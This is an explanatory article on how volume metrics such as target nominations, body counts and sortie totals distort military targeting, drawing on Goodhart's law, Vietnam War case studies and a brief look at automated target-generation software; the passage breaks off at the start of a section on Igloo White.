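# Counting targets: how volume metrics distort military targeting, and whether automated target generation makes it worse

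## How targets are chosen and how the work is measured

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, with what means and for what purpose. Most of it is desk work, in which analysts study an adversary, propose places, objects or people to attack, check the proposals against the commander's aims and the law, and later try to find out what the attacks did. Commanders need to know whether this work is going well, and the easiest figures to get are volumes, such as targets proposed, sorties flown or enemy soldiers killed. Critics have argued at least since the Vietnam War, when US commanders tracked progress by counting enemy dead, that using such figures to judge the work ends up changing it. Software that can propose targets much faster than analysts can has renewed this criticism.

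### From objective to target list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which covers US operations involving more than one service, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) both set out how targeting should run, as a cycle of six phases. The commander states objectives and guidance. Staffs develop targets, then work out which weapons or other means suit each one. The commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and an assessment of the results informs the next cycle. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in the Royal United Services Institute paper *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, describe the process more simply: planners identify the effects that would achieve a military goal, then match their capabilities to targets that would produce those effects.

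The US Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that a commander might engage. NATO's definition is broader, covering any area, structure, object, person or group on which a capability can have an effect, and the United States filed a formal reservation against it. The difference matters because the function connects a target to a purpose. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the rule from a Pentagon manual on target development: before a board can validate an entity as a target, its function must be "tied to commander's objectives" and an attack on it must meet the law of war. By the manual's reasoning, a terrorist network is an adversary rather than a target, but a front company is a target if it ships weapons for the network. Staffs must also answer questions about consequences,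 including how the adversary is likely to react to the loss, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*.

Staff groups called targeting cells research, nominate and check targets. A target nomination is a formal proposal to add a place, object or person to the list of things to attack. In the US system, nominations usually come from the component commands (the air, land, maritime and special operations headquarters under a joint commander), but national agencies, supporting commands and the joint commander's own staff can also make them. US doctrine uses the word "nominate" for two different steps. A cell first nominates an entity for research, which opens an electronic folder on it. Once the folder is complete and a board has approved the target, a command nominates it for attack within a set period, such as that of one air tasking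 order, the schedule for aircraft. A figure for "targets nominated" is therefore ambiguous unless the source specifies which step it counts.

The checks take place between the two nominations. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the cell review whether the entity is what the folder describes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this step optional and warn against requiring it for every target, because that would leave the agencies too little capacity for the risky ones, such as sites that analysts may have mischaracterised or that civilians also use. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' assessment. NATO leaves vetting to its member nations, and its own intelligence staff instead check the quality of the supporting intelligence.

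Validation is the check that a proposed target serves the commander's objectives and that forces may lawfully attack it. It is the only step at which someone has to state the purpose of the attack. In NATO, a Target Validation Board carries out the check, chaired by the commander or a delegate and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff.

A valid target then goes on a list that determines what forces may do with it. This is the joint target list or, if some condition applies (no cluster munitions, for example), the restricted target list. Hospitals, embassies and other protected sites go on a separate no-strike list. The commander approves a prioritised list of valid targets for the coming period. The draft may well hold more targets than the available forces can engage, so US planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Some surplus of nominations over strikes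 is normal, and an extra nomination beyond the line raises the target count before it contributes anything to the campaign. Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through the same checks faster and with less information in their target folders, which is called dynamic targeting.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also write in the US manual that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to other targets in the same system, and that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. Counting targets ignores this because it gives each one the same weight.

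### A fuel depot, step by step

Suppose a joint commander wants to keep an enemy armoured corps from attacking across a river for the next month. That is the campaign objective, the military or political result that the commander's strikes should bring about. Analysts in the air component's targeting cell study the corps's fuel supply as a system of refineries, pipelines, storage sites and lorries. They choose a depot that issues 500 tonnes a day, which is what the corps burns when it attacks. The corps has no other source of resupply. Its forward units hold another 2,000 tonnes, enough for four days of an attack that would take ten. Enemy engineers would need about two weeks to repair the depot after serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the forward stock "reserves" and the ability to repair the damage "recuperation". Analysts estimate both to judge how soon a strike will take effect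 and when forces will have to repeat it.

The cell opens a folder and picks eleven aimpoints: ten storage tanks and a pump house. Because the depot also supplies a nearby town, headquarters asks for vetting, and the agencies confirm that most of the fuel goes to the corps. The validation board finds that losing the fuel would hold up the attack, that the depot is a lawful military objective and that the expected harm to civilians would not be excessive. It puts the depot on the restricted list, on condition that aircraft strike at night, when civilian drivers are away. The air component nominates the depot for the next day's schedule, it ranks above the cut line, and aircraft bomb it.

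Damage assessment establishes what a strike hit and what effect it had, and it has three layers. The first is physical damage, and imagery the next morning shows eight fuel tanks burnt out and the pump house collapsed. The second is function, which the depot has also lost, since no lorries are leaving with fuel. The third is the effect on the whole system, in this case the corps's ability to attack. With four days of fuel for a ten-day operation, the corps cannot attack, at least until the repairs are finished, so the aircraft will have to come back in about two weeks.

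But if the corps has buried 10,000 tonnes of fuel in a forest and the analysts missed it, the same bombs burn the same tanks and the attack still goes ahead on schedule.

| Count | What has happened to the depot | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Targets nominated | A cell has proposed it | Whether a board will accept it |
| Targets validated | A board has found it relevant and lawful | Whether forces will attack it |
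| Targets struck | Bombs have hit it | Whether it still works |
| Targets destroyed | It can no longer issue fuel | Whether the corps has other fuel |
| Effects achieved | The corps cannot attack | How long that will last |

A headquarters would make the same entries for the depot in the first four rows whether or not there was buried fuel. The buried fuel would change only the last row, which is the only one the commander asked for.

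The count also depends on the unit. If aircraft return every two weeks, an official could truthfully announce the month's work against this depot as one target, eleven aimpoints or three strikes.

### Performance and effectiveness

Staffs call the two kinds of figure in the table measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. A measure of performance records what one's own forces did, such as sorties flown or targets nominated, validated and struck. A measure of effectiveness records whether those actions moved the enemy or the war toward the objective. For the depot, a reasonable measure of effectiveness would be the number of enemy brigades with enough fuel for a ten-day attack. The number of targets destroyed is harder to classify, because it describes a loss to the enemy and so looks like a result. But unless destruction is itself the objective, that number is weak evidence of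 progress, as the buried fuel shows.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to develop both kinds of measure in the first phase of the cycle, alongside the objectives. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) calls assessments the foundation of effective targeting. But a cell can total its nominations by the evening, while the effects of a strike may take days, weeks or months to appear, and the Joint Chiefs advise patience. NATO concedes that judging accurately whether a measure of effectiveness has been met is "very difficult to achieve at the tactical level", and treats it as work for a higher headquarters. If the armoured corps stays on its side of the river, the cause may be the strike, the weather or a change of plan by its government, and even a higher headquarters may be unable to tell which.

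A targeting cell that has to report every day will report measures of its performance, such as the number of targets it nominates, because it has little else to report. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The figures have some use, since a commander who sees nominations fall sharply learns something about whether the cell has enough analysts. The risk begins when superiors reward the cell for the number of nominations or set a quota.

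### Goodhart's law

The general form of that risk is called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had made a related point about public administration: the more officials rely on a social indicator for their decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the two with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. *Proxy failure* (von Gaudecker and Stenhammar) attributes the best-known version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",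 using "target" to mean a goal rather than something to attack.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that can make a measure fail in this way. They imagine a decision-maker who cares about a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy for it, M, and accepts every option whose M reaches some threshold. In targeting, G might be how much the loss of a site would hamper the enemy, and M might be the score analysts give the site in its folder.

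Their simplest case, which they call regressional, arises from random error alone. If M equals G plus random noise, then picking the highest scores also favours lucky errors. A cell that ranks depots by the lorries visible in one satellite pass will put some depots at the top only because the satellite passed at a busy time. Suppose that true worth and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. A depot that scores four points above average will then, on average, be worth only two points more than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to correct, because Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how far to mark down a high score. These positions are compatible, because the discount corrects what a commander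 should expect from the top of the list as a whole but does not identify which depots were seen at a busy time.

The harm from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, a higher M can go with a lower G among the top scores. The equivalent in a target file would be a misread document that gets an empty warehouse listed as the enemy's main depot, which would put it at the top of the list.

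Extremal failure comes from pushing a measure beyond the range in which it worked. Suppose that destroying each of the first ten depots reduced fuel deliveries to the front. Headquarters concludes that the number of depots destroyed is a good guide to lost deliveries, and asks for a hundred in total. The cell finds ninety more, but they are filling stations and farm tanks that never supplied the corps. The relationship held only for large military depots. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to foresee than the regressional kind, because the change can be sharp.

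In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a headquarters might gauge fuel deliveries from the radio traffic of enemy supply units, and then order strikes on their relay masts. Radio traffic would collapse and the indicator would improve, but the lorries would keep driving. This can happen without anyone lying, even if the correlation was sound before the strikes.

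Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. An enemy corps that realises its opponent is hunting for storage tanks, for example, can put up dummy ones. But the people who work under the measure can do as much damage. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Von Gaudecker and Stenhammar use the example of Hanoi in 1902, where the authorities paid for rat tails and residents cut off the tails. An analyst with a quota of nominations can inflate the count more easily, and without making a false entry, by listing the depot's ten tanks and its pump house as eleven targets.

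The four often occur together, and a quota could easily set off several at once. These models show only how a count could go wrong. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether counting changed what a particular force attacked.

### What an automated target generator does

An automated target generator is software that combines intelligence data and proposes targets for people to approve. Its inputs may include satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, phone locations, informants' reports and records of earlier targets. It produces a list of places, objects or people, typically with a location, a category, supporting evidence and a score for each. Operators can set the threshold score for inclusion, and lowering it makes the list longer.

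Existing systems differ in how much of the targeting cycle they cover. Tollast and colleagues write that Israeli systems store targets ahead of a conflict in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. In Israel, such a stock of researched targets is called a target bank. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and partly automate its targeting work. Much of the appeal of these systems is that they can handle more targets. Planned counter-terrorism strikes might come once every few weeks, whereas a large war can require hundreds of targets a day. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 a day, which is a measure of performance.

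Generating targets faster does not by itself make them better or worse. A generator could relieve analysts of routine searching and give them more time to ask whether the corps has fuel buried in a forest, or it could fill the list with farm tanks. Software that recognises fuel storage in images will find both the depot and the farm tanks, but the images do not show that the commander wants a month's delay at a river. That aim affects the process only if people account for it when they choose categories, construct the score or validate targets. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they consider the problem especially serious in artificial intelligence. Applied to targeting, their argument is a prediction. Testing it requires finding out whether counting volume changes what targeting cells nominate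 and, if it does, whether automation strengthens the effect.

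## Vietnam: counting the enemy dead

The United States sent ground troops to South Vietnam in 1965 to fight the communist-led southern insurgents, whom Americans called the Viet Cong, and the regular army of North Vietnam. The campaign's political objective was a stable, non-communist South Vietnamese state that could stand on its own. Commanders could not measure progress towards this on a map. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where American commanders could count troops ashore, ground taken and Germans killed or captured, and could reasonably treat these as steps towards winning. In Vietnam there was no clear front line, and occupying ground no longer meant much.

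### Why attrition needed a body count

Washington never allowed the military to launch large ground invasions of Laos or North Vietnam. Commanders therefore put much of their hope in attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers in the South faster than the enemy could replace them. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave this goal to General William Westmoreland, head of the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. They also told him to bring more of the population into secure areas and to pacify (establish government control over) priority districts. Daddis writes that Westmoreland took these goals in sequence, starting with attrition.

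American officials used the term "crossover point" for the moment when enemy losses would exceed replacements. For example, if the enemy adds 8,000 soldiers a month and loses 7,000, its army grows by 1,000 a month. If the Americans can raise those losses to 9,000, the army shrinks by 1,000 a month, and its leaders may eventually give up. A body count covers only the losses. The enemy's strength and its replacements have to come from intelligence estimates.

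Destroying enemy forces was itself the objective in at least the first stage of Westmoreland's attrition plan, so the body count had a better claim than most counts to measure effectiveness. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, name McNamara as its originator and quote his defence of it from his memoirs, that loss of life is one of the things a government should count in a war of attrition. The Cambridge University Press chapter *The War in Numbers* (2024) casts some doubt on his importance. Military briefings were still full of statistics long after he left office.

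Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows how such fighting looked on paper. American forces went into Tay Ninh province, north-west of Saigon, to find and destroy a Viet Cong division. Aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. On one day the Americans had one soldier killed and 23 wounded and claimed 170 enemy casualties, and the general in charge was extremely satisfied with the operation. Daddis considers the gains short-lived. Much of the Viet Cong's power came from its political organisation in the villages, which the Americans overlooked while hunting for large units.

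### From the battlefield to the total

After a fight, soldiers searched the ground where they could, and their commander reported a number of enemy dead. MACV based its figures for enemy losses mainly on these reports. To allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again, it added 28 losses for every 100 known dead, and by 1967 it was adding 35. A report of 100 bodies then added 135 losses to the national figures, even if an officer had invented the count.

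Some officers invented body counts, and others counted civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy soldiers. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, had commanded a battalion in Vietnam. He recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he did not know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them. His callers had a report to fill in and would evidently accept any number.

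Body counts affected officers' careers. Command posts in the rear kept running scores on large chalkboards, and Blanken and Lepore cite a historian's finding that the Army rewarded units and officers for high body counts with promotions, medals and time off from field duty. An officer who did not report high counts hurt his chances of promotion, according to *The War in Numbers*. Most officers held a field command for only six or twelve months. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, points out that a commander could raise the body count in that time, but building roads or winning support for the government took longer.

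Douglas Kinnard, an Army general who later became a political scientist, overheard a conversation that illustrates the pressure. In the version in his obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), a colonel in line for a brigade told a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find.

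Westmoreland also issued a special commendation to the 11th Infantry Brigade for killing 128 of the enemy at My Lai in 1968. The dead were civilians, and *A My Lai a Month* (Type Investigations, 2008) reports that American troops killed more than 500 of them.

### What officers said about the figures

In 1974 Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. The bookseller World of Books gives the response rate as 67 per cent, and Jones (2026), in an article for the Army War College, gives 64 per cent, so between 111 and 116 generals replied. Of these, 61 per cent called the body counts "often inflated", and 55 per cent thought the kill ratio, which compared enemy losses with friendly ones, was a misleading way to estimate progress. In added comments, one general described the false reporting as a blot on the Army's honour. History News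 Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes another, who wrote that many commanders had sent in false reports to keep their posts.

Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that 61 per cent had called the count "grossly exaggerated". That overstates the answer they chose, which was about how often officers inflated the figures, not by how much. Few of the generals would have counted bodies themselves, and they answered after American combat units had gone home. But they had run the war, and the counts they now criticised had helped to make their reputations.

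An earlier study, the US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970), surveyed serving officers. Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, ordered this study of the officer corps in April 1970. Its staff collected questionnaires from 415 officers and held discussions with about 250 of them. When the officers described in their own words how conduct fell short of the Army's ideals, 189 of the 415 raised distorted reporting, the most common theme. Asked about causes, 126 cited unrealistic goals and quotas and 84 cited statistical pressure.

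The example the officers gave most often was the efficiency report, in which a superior rates an officer. They also cited the body count, along with figures for absence without leave and for pacification, so the 189 is not a tally of officers who said that body counts were false. The sample does not represent the whole officer corps, because it contained many officers whom the Army had picked for its senior colleges, though these officers had done well out of the system they were criticising. The US Army War College could not tell whether the misuse of statistics produced dishonest reports or resulted from inexperienced management. It noted that officers objected to the misuse of indicators, not to their existence.

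### Did the count change the fighting?

A false report misleads headquarters, but the troops who filed it may have fought just as they would have without a body count. There is less evidence about whether the count changed what they attacked than about false reporting.

The clearest case involves boat searches rather than body counts. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by the number of fishing boats they searched each month. *The War in Numbers* cites the memoir of a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols. He recalled that crews responded by going where there were the most fishing boats, and spent less time where they were more likely to find the insurgents. This is one man's recollection, but it describes how a performance measure can redirect a search without anyone having to falsify the count.

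Askonas argues that commanders in the ground war sent troops on unnecessary missions and pursued enemy units at the expense of pacification, because the body count was the one figure they could reliably affect. A general in Kinnard's survey shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies. In her account of the Army's files on war-crimes investigations, Deborah Nelson lists the body count, free-fire zones and indiscriminate firepower among the policies that led to atrocities. These policies operated at the same time and often in the same places, so it is hard to say how much of the killing any one of them caused.

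When Kinnard took over an artillery command in May 1969, he asked to see who chose the "intelligence targets" for night firing, and on what data. A first lieutenant came in and picked points at random from the parts of the map where firing was allowed. That had been the method for several months. Kinnard's account does not mention a quota, so it does not prove that counting was to blame, but it does show that a headquarters could keep producing targets without intelligence or real validation.

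The most disputed operation is Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division fought from December 1968 to the end of May 1969 in the Mekong Delta, the densely settled rice country in the far south. Major General Julian Ewell, whom Askonas calls a body count enthusiast, commanded the division. Peace talks were starting in Paris, and according to Type Investigations the purpose was to bring as much of the Delta's population as possible under the South Vietnamese government's control. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured. It lost 267 Americans and collected 748 weapons.

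The division recovered about one weapon for every 15 people it said it had killed, although the guerrillas were well armed. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since weapons can sink in canals and survivors can carry them away. A senior officer of the division said that helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemy soldiers in open fields. Villagers told a reporter that these people were farmers at work. In May 1970, a soldier who had taken part in the operation wrote to Westmoreland that the division's killings amounted to a My Lai every month for over a year. *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, published by the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration, acknowledges that journalists questioned the ratio and that some people alleged large numbers of civilian deaths.

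The ratio alone cannot show whether the division invented deaths or killed people who were not fighting. The villagers' and the soldier's accounts support the second explanation for an unknown part of the total. Either explanation would discredit the figure as a measure of attrition, and the second would mean that pressure for numbers had led the division to kill a great many civilians.

Askonas reports that the officials in charge of pacification were furious about Speedy Express and believed it had undone years of work. Creighton Abrams, who had succeeded Westmoreland in Saigon, nevertheless gave Ewell a higher command. The Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded security and living conditions across South Vietnam, provides some evidence against the officials' view. It put 60 per cent of the hamlets it rated under reasonable government control in January 1969 and 81 per cent a year later.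 But these national figures cannot isolate what one division did in the Delta, and officers whose careers depended on the ratings often inflated them. Nobody has measured the damage, so the case that Speedy Express set back its own objective rests on the plausible judgement of people who worked there.

### Kerr's argument about rewards

Blanken and Lepore start from a comparison of two wars in the management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. American conscripts in both the Second World War and Vietnam wanted to go home. In the Second World War they could do so only once the war was won, so their interest matched the government's. In Vietnam they left after a one-year tour whether the war was going well or badly, so their interest was to survive the year. Career officers also wanted promotion, for which they needed good numbers. The government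 hoped for a stable South Vietnam, but neither incentive rewarded progress toward it.

Blanken and Lepore turn this into a formal model with two players. The principal is the political and military leadership, which wants success, and the agent is the armed force in the field. Success, v, depends on the agent's actions, a, and on the state of the war, ω, such as the enemy's strength. The agent sees the state before it acts, but the principal can't see the state, the actions or the success, so it has to rely on a metric, p, which also depends on a and ω.

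The agent is one of two types. One understands what success requires and pursues it regardless of the metric. The other maximizes the metric, either because it has no stake in success or because it cannot tell how to achieve it. The principal does not know which type the agent is.

Economists usually worry in such models that the agent will be lazy. Blanken and Lepore instead assume that soldiers always work at full effort, so the only question is where they direct it. The reward can therefore be tiny. If soldiers work at full effort anyway and care only about their score, they will choose the same actions for a medal as for a large sum of money.

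A metric is informative if the principal can work out from it how the war is going. It gives good incentives if the action that raises it most also does most for success. Blanken and Lepore show with a small example that a metric can have either quality without the other. In their example, the enemy is weak or strong, and the agent can attack directly or indirectly. A direct attack is the right choice against a weak enemy, and an indirect attack is the right choice against a strong one. The paper's labels for the success values do not quite match its discussion, so this table follows the discussion.

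| Enemy | Attack | Success | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | Indirect | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Under metric 1, an agent that cares only about its score attacks a weak enemy directly and a strong one indirectly, which is what the principal wants. But it scores 1 in both cases, so the principal cannot tell from the score whether a success was worth 20 or 2.

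Under metric 2, the same agent attacks a weak enemy indirectly, because that scores 1 instead of 0, and a strong enemy directly, because that scores 2 instead of 1. The scores now differ, so a principal who understands the agent can always deduce the enemy's strength. But the agent also always chooses the wrong attack. Success falls to 5 against a weak enemy and to 0 against a strong one, which is the worst outcome in the table even though it has the highest score. If the two states are equally likely, average success is 11 under metric 1 and 2.5 under metric 2.

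### Two results, and how well they fit Vietnam

In practice a principal has to decide how much to invest in each quality. Call the information in a metric x, the quality of its incentives y, and the principal's probability that the agent pursues success q. With the symbols slightly simplified, the principal's expected payoff is

U = q[V₀ − K₀(x)] + (1 − q)[V₁(y) − K₁(x, y)] − C(x + y)

V₀ is the expected success if the agent pursues success, and V₁ is the expected success if it pursues the metric. K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding future costs of continuing the war. C is the cost of the metric, which rises at an increasing rate as x and y increase. Better information lowers the cost of the war by the same amount for both types of agent. Better incentives help only if the agent is pursuing the metric, so they look less worthwhile as q rises.

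The first result is that leaders spend too little on incentives and too much on information when their agent is chasing the metric but they think it may be pursuing success. Because the cost depends on information and incentives together, spending less on incentives lowers the marginal cost of information. Spending on information alone is the correct choice in a war where leaders can rightly be sure that their forces pursue success, which is how Blanken and Lepore see the Second World War.

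The second result is that such leaders will be too optimistic. If troops who are trying to win the war kill 1,000 enemy soldiers in a month, the deaths are a by-product of a sensible campaign, and the war must be going well to produce so many. Troops who are trying to raise the body count could reach 1,000 in much worse conditions, by doing things that help less. Leaders who see a report of 1,000 dead and give any weight to the first explanation when the second is true will overestimate how well the war is going.

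Blanken and Lepore find this pattern in Vietnam. Official statistics showed that the enemy had passed the crossover point in December 1966. In November 1967, Westmoreland told Americans there was light at the end of the tunnel. At the end of January 1968, the communists launched the Tet Offensive across South Vietnam.

The optimism theorem may not apply to the body count, the metric it is meant to explain, even if its basic intuition is sound. Its proof requires that, for any given action, any change in conditions that raises the metric also raises success. Neither metric in the table meets that requirement, and the body count probably did not either. When North Vietnam sent more soldiers south, American troops doing what they had done before would find more people to kill, while the war became harder to win.

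The model also assumes that leaders want the truth but cannot see it. MACV's estimates of enemy strength in 1967 do not fit that assumption. *The War in Numbers* recounts that by May MACV's intelligence chief was ready to raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half and to double the figure for political cadres. Westmoreland, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, blocked the change. That autumn MACV dropped the militia and the cadres from the total, which fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October. It estimated that 55,744 North Vietnamese regulars were in the South as Tet began, but by July it had revised the figure for that same month to 93,501.

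Measuring progress by attrition also depends on estimates of enemy strength. If leaders keep those estimates low, the crossover point looks close even when the body count is accurate. Some of the optimism of 1967 therefore came from headquarters, and better incentives for battalion commanders would not have corrected it.

### The case for the count

Daddis calls it an "inaccurate simplification" to say that the Army judged the war simply by counting bodies. It also tried to measure pacification, the progress of its counterinsurgency and the training of South Vietnamese troops. Askonas, who relies heavily on Daddis's research, writes that more than 180 metrics reached the American command. Computers in Saigon processed them day and night. He thinks the command's problem was that it had too much data and no strategy by which to judge which figures mattered. He adds that the body count had a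 legitimate use, since much of the enemy force consisted of well-equipped, centrally organised units, and a commander fighting such units needs to know their losses.

The totals may also have been roughly right. Askonas thinks they were off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, because the largest share of the claimed dead came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more cautious than in infantry patrols. *The War in Numbers* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It describes the body counts as wildly exaggerated, but holds that uncounted deaths at least roughly made up for the invented ones. Troops could seldom inspect the places they had shelled or bombed, so they missed many of the dead there, and the counts also left out deaths from disease and bodies that the enemy carried away.

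The two explanations are hard to reconcile, since one assumes that bombed areas were carefully assessed and the other that they were not. Outside evidence is too imprecise to settle the matter. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers were killed from 1965 to 1972. Vietnam later put its losses for the whole war at 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing, figures so round that they are probably estimates. They are consistent with an accurate American total, but they could not reveal a 20 per cent error in it.

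Even if the revisionists are right about the total, it would still have been useless for judging the people who supplied it. For example, one battalion might kill 50 enemy soldiers and report 100, while another kills 100 but honestly reports 50 because the rest lie under jungle that nobody can search. Their combined total of 150 is correct, but a general who promotes by the count will reward the first commander, who lied and whose battalion killed half as many. The errors cancel only in the total. A correct total can also include dead farmers in place of soldiers whose deaths went uncounted.

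Askonas thinks the worst damage happened in the field. He argues that body counts would have remained valuable if MACV had been able to collect them in complete secrecy. They lost their value because they were used to grade the officers who supplied them, an example of Goodhart's law. More metrics would not have solved this, since the same career pressure distorted the hamlet ratings. If the revisionists are right, the popular story that false totals fooled the high command is wrong. They believe the command knew fairly well how many people it was killing, but misjudged how many losses North Vietnam would accept and how easily North Vietnamese troops could limit those losses by refusing to fight.

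Most of the evidence about behaviour in the field is testimony. None of these works compares units whose superiors pressed hard for high body counts with otherwise similar units whose superiors did not, which would be the most direct test of whether the count changed what soldiers did. The records needed for such a comparison may exist. *Beyond body counts* (2025) is one of the first systematic efforts to clean and chart the US government's files on ground combat in Vietnam, which document incidents initiated by each side. Even after cleaning, the files would still reflect what officers at the time chose to report.

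## The air war in Indochina: counting sorties and trucks

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so four jets that attack a bridge together fly four sorties, whether or not the bridge falls. The sortie total is more trustworthy than the body count because staff at airfields and on carriers knew how many aircraft they launched. But it is a measure of performance, and doesn't necessarily show how the flights affected the war.

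Sorties mattered most in Rolling Thunder, the US bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. According to an official US Department of Defense history, the campaign aimed to make the war in the South more burdensome for the communists and eventually bring them to negotiate.

### A common currency for two services

Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander in Honolulu, ran the campaign through separate Air Force and Navy commanders. Welsh explains that from December 1965 a system of "route packages" gave the Navy targets near the coast and the Air Force those further inland. Neither service held ground or could easily prove that its own bombs had changed Hanoi's mind, but both could count the sorties they flew. In Washington, President Lyndon Johnson set the number of sorties that commanders could fly, and the Pentagon planned its budgets in sorties. *Nation Building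 Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) names sorties flown and bomb tonnage dropped as the Air Force's favoured measures.

By the end, Navy and Marine aircraft had flown 152,399 attack sorties against North Vietnam and Air Force aircraft had flown 153,784, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The totals differ by less than 1 per cent. Competition between the services could explain this, but so could an even division of the work.

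The best-known accusation about sorties concerns 1966. According to accounts of the air war, bombs ran short that year, and aircraft took off with partial loads to keep the number of sorties from falling. Sending two half-loaded aircraft instead of one full one doubles the count and exposes twice as many crews to enemy fire without adding to the bombs dropped. Sortie totals cannot confirm the story, because a half-empty aircraft counts the same as a full one. Confirming it would require monthly figures for bombs carried per sortie, compared with the stocks at each base, and an order or testimony explaining the partial loads. Light loads alone would prove little, since a crew may carry fewer bombs to fly farther, so without evidence of motive the allegation is plausible but unconfirmed.

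On 31 March 1968, President Johnson confined the bombing to the southern part of North Vietnam. The budget plan had assumed 25,829 attack sorties over North Vietnam and Laos in the next eight weeks. Aircraft flew 25,321, or 98 per cent of the plan, because commanders sent to Laos the missions they could no longer fly in the North. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War* (Thayer 1975), a collection of wartime reports by the Pentagon's systems analysts, gives these figures. The analysts expected the new targets to be at least as useful as the old ones, so the diversion may have been sensible. Still, a large cut in the permitted targets had almost no effect on the number of sorties flown.

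### What the sorties achieved

The analysts tried to use ratios to relate effort to results. In January 1967 they reported that armed reconnaissance, in which aircraft hunt for trucks, boats and trains, was becoming less productive. Pilots had destroyed or damaged 272 moving targets per 1,000 sorties in the second quarter of 1966 but only 145 in the fourth. In April the analysts reversed this finding because their first source had included most attacks on fixed targets in its count of armed reconnaissance sorties. A second source excluded those attacks and showed a rise from 348 moving targets per 1,000 sorties in the second quarter to 430 in the fourth.

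In a February 1968 study, analysts measured the bombing by its economic cost to North Vietnam instead of by sorties. They estimated that over three years the country lost $294 million in production and $164 million in buildings and equipment, a total of $458 million. Over the same years, its allies gave it $490 million more in economic aid than they would have at the pre-war rate. The analysts concluded that, by this standard, the air war had not been very successful. They left out its effects on morale and diplomacy, and they thought ordinary people probably had fewer goods to buy.

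Other assessments differed more. In the summer of 1966 the Jasons, a group of university scientists McNamara had consulted, found "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004). In its own review of that year, quoted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *RIPPLE SALVO… #291*, Pacific Command said the bombing had weakened the economy and disrupted transport, and recommended continuing it. Both could be right, since the war in the South needed only a small part of what the North imported. In May 1968 Thayer's analysts found no evidence that the earlier attacks had denied enemy forces in the South the supplies they needed.

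### Igloo White, step by step

The Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and sensors instead. McNamara adopted the idea, and the part that survived, Igloo White, began operating on 1 December 1967. It monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

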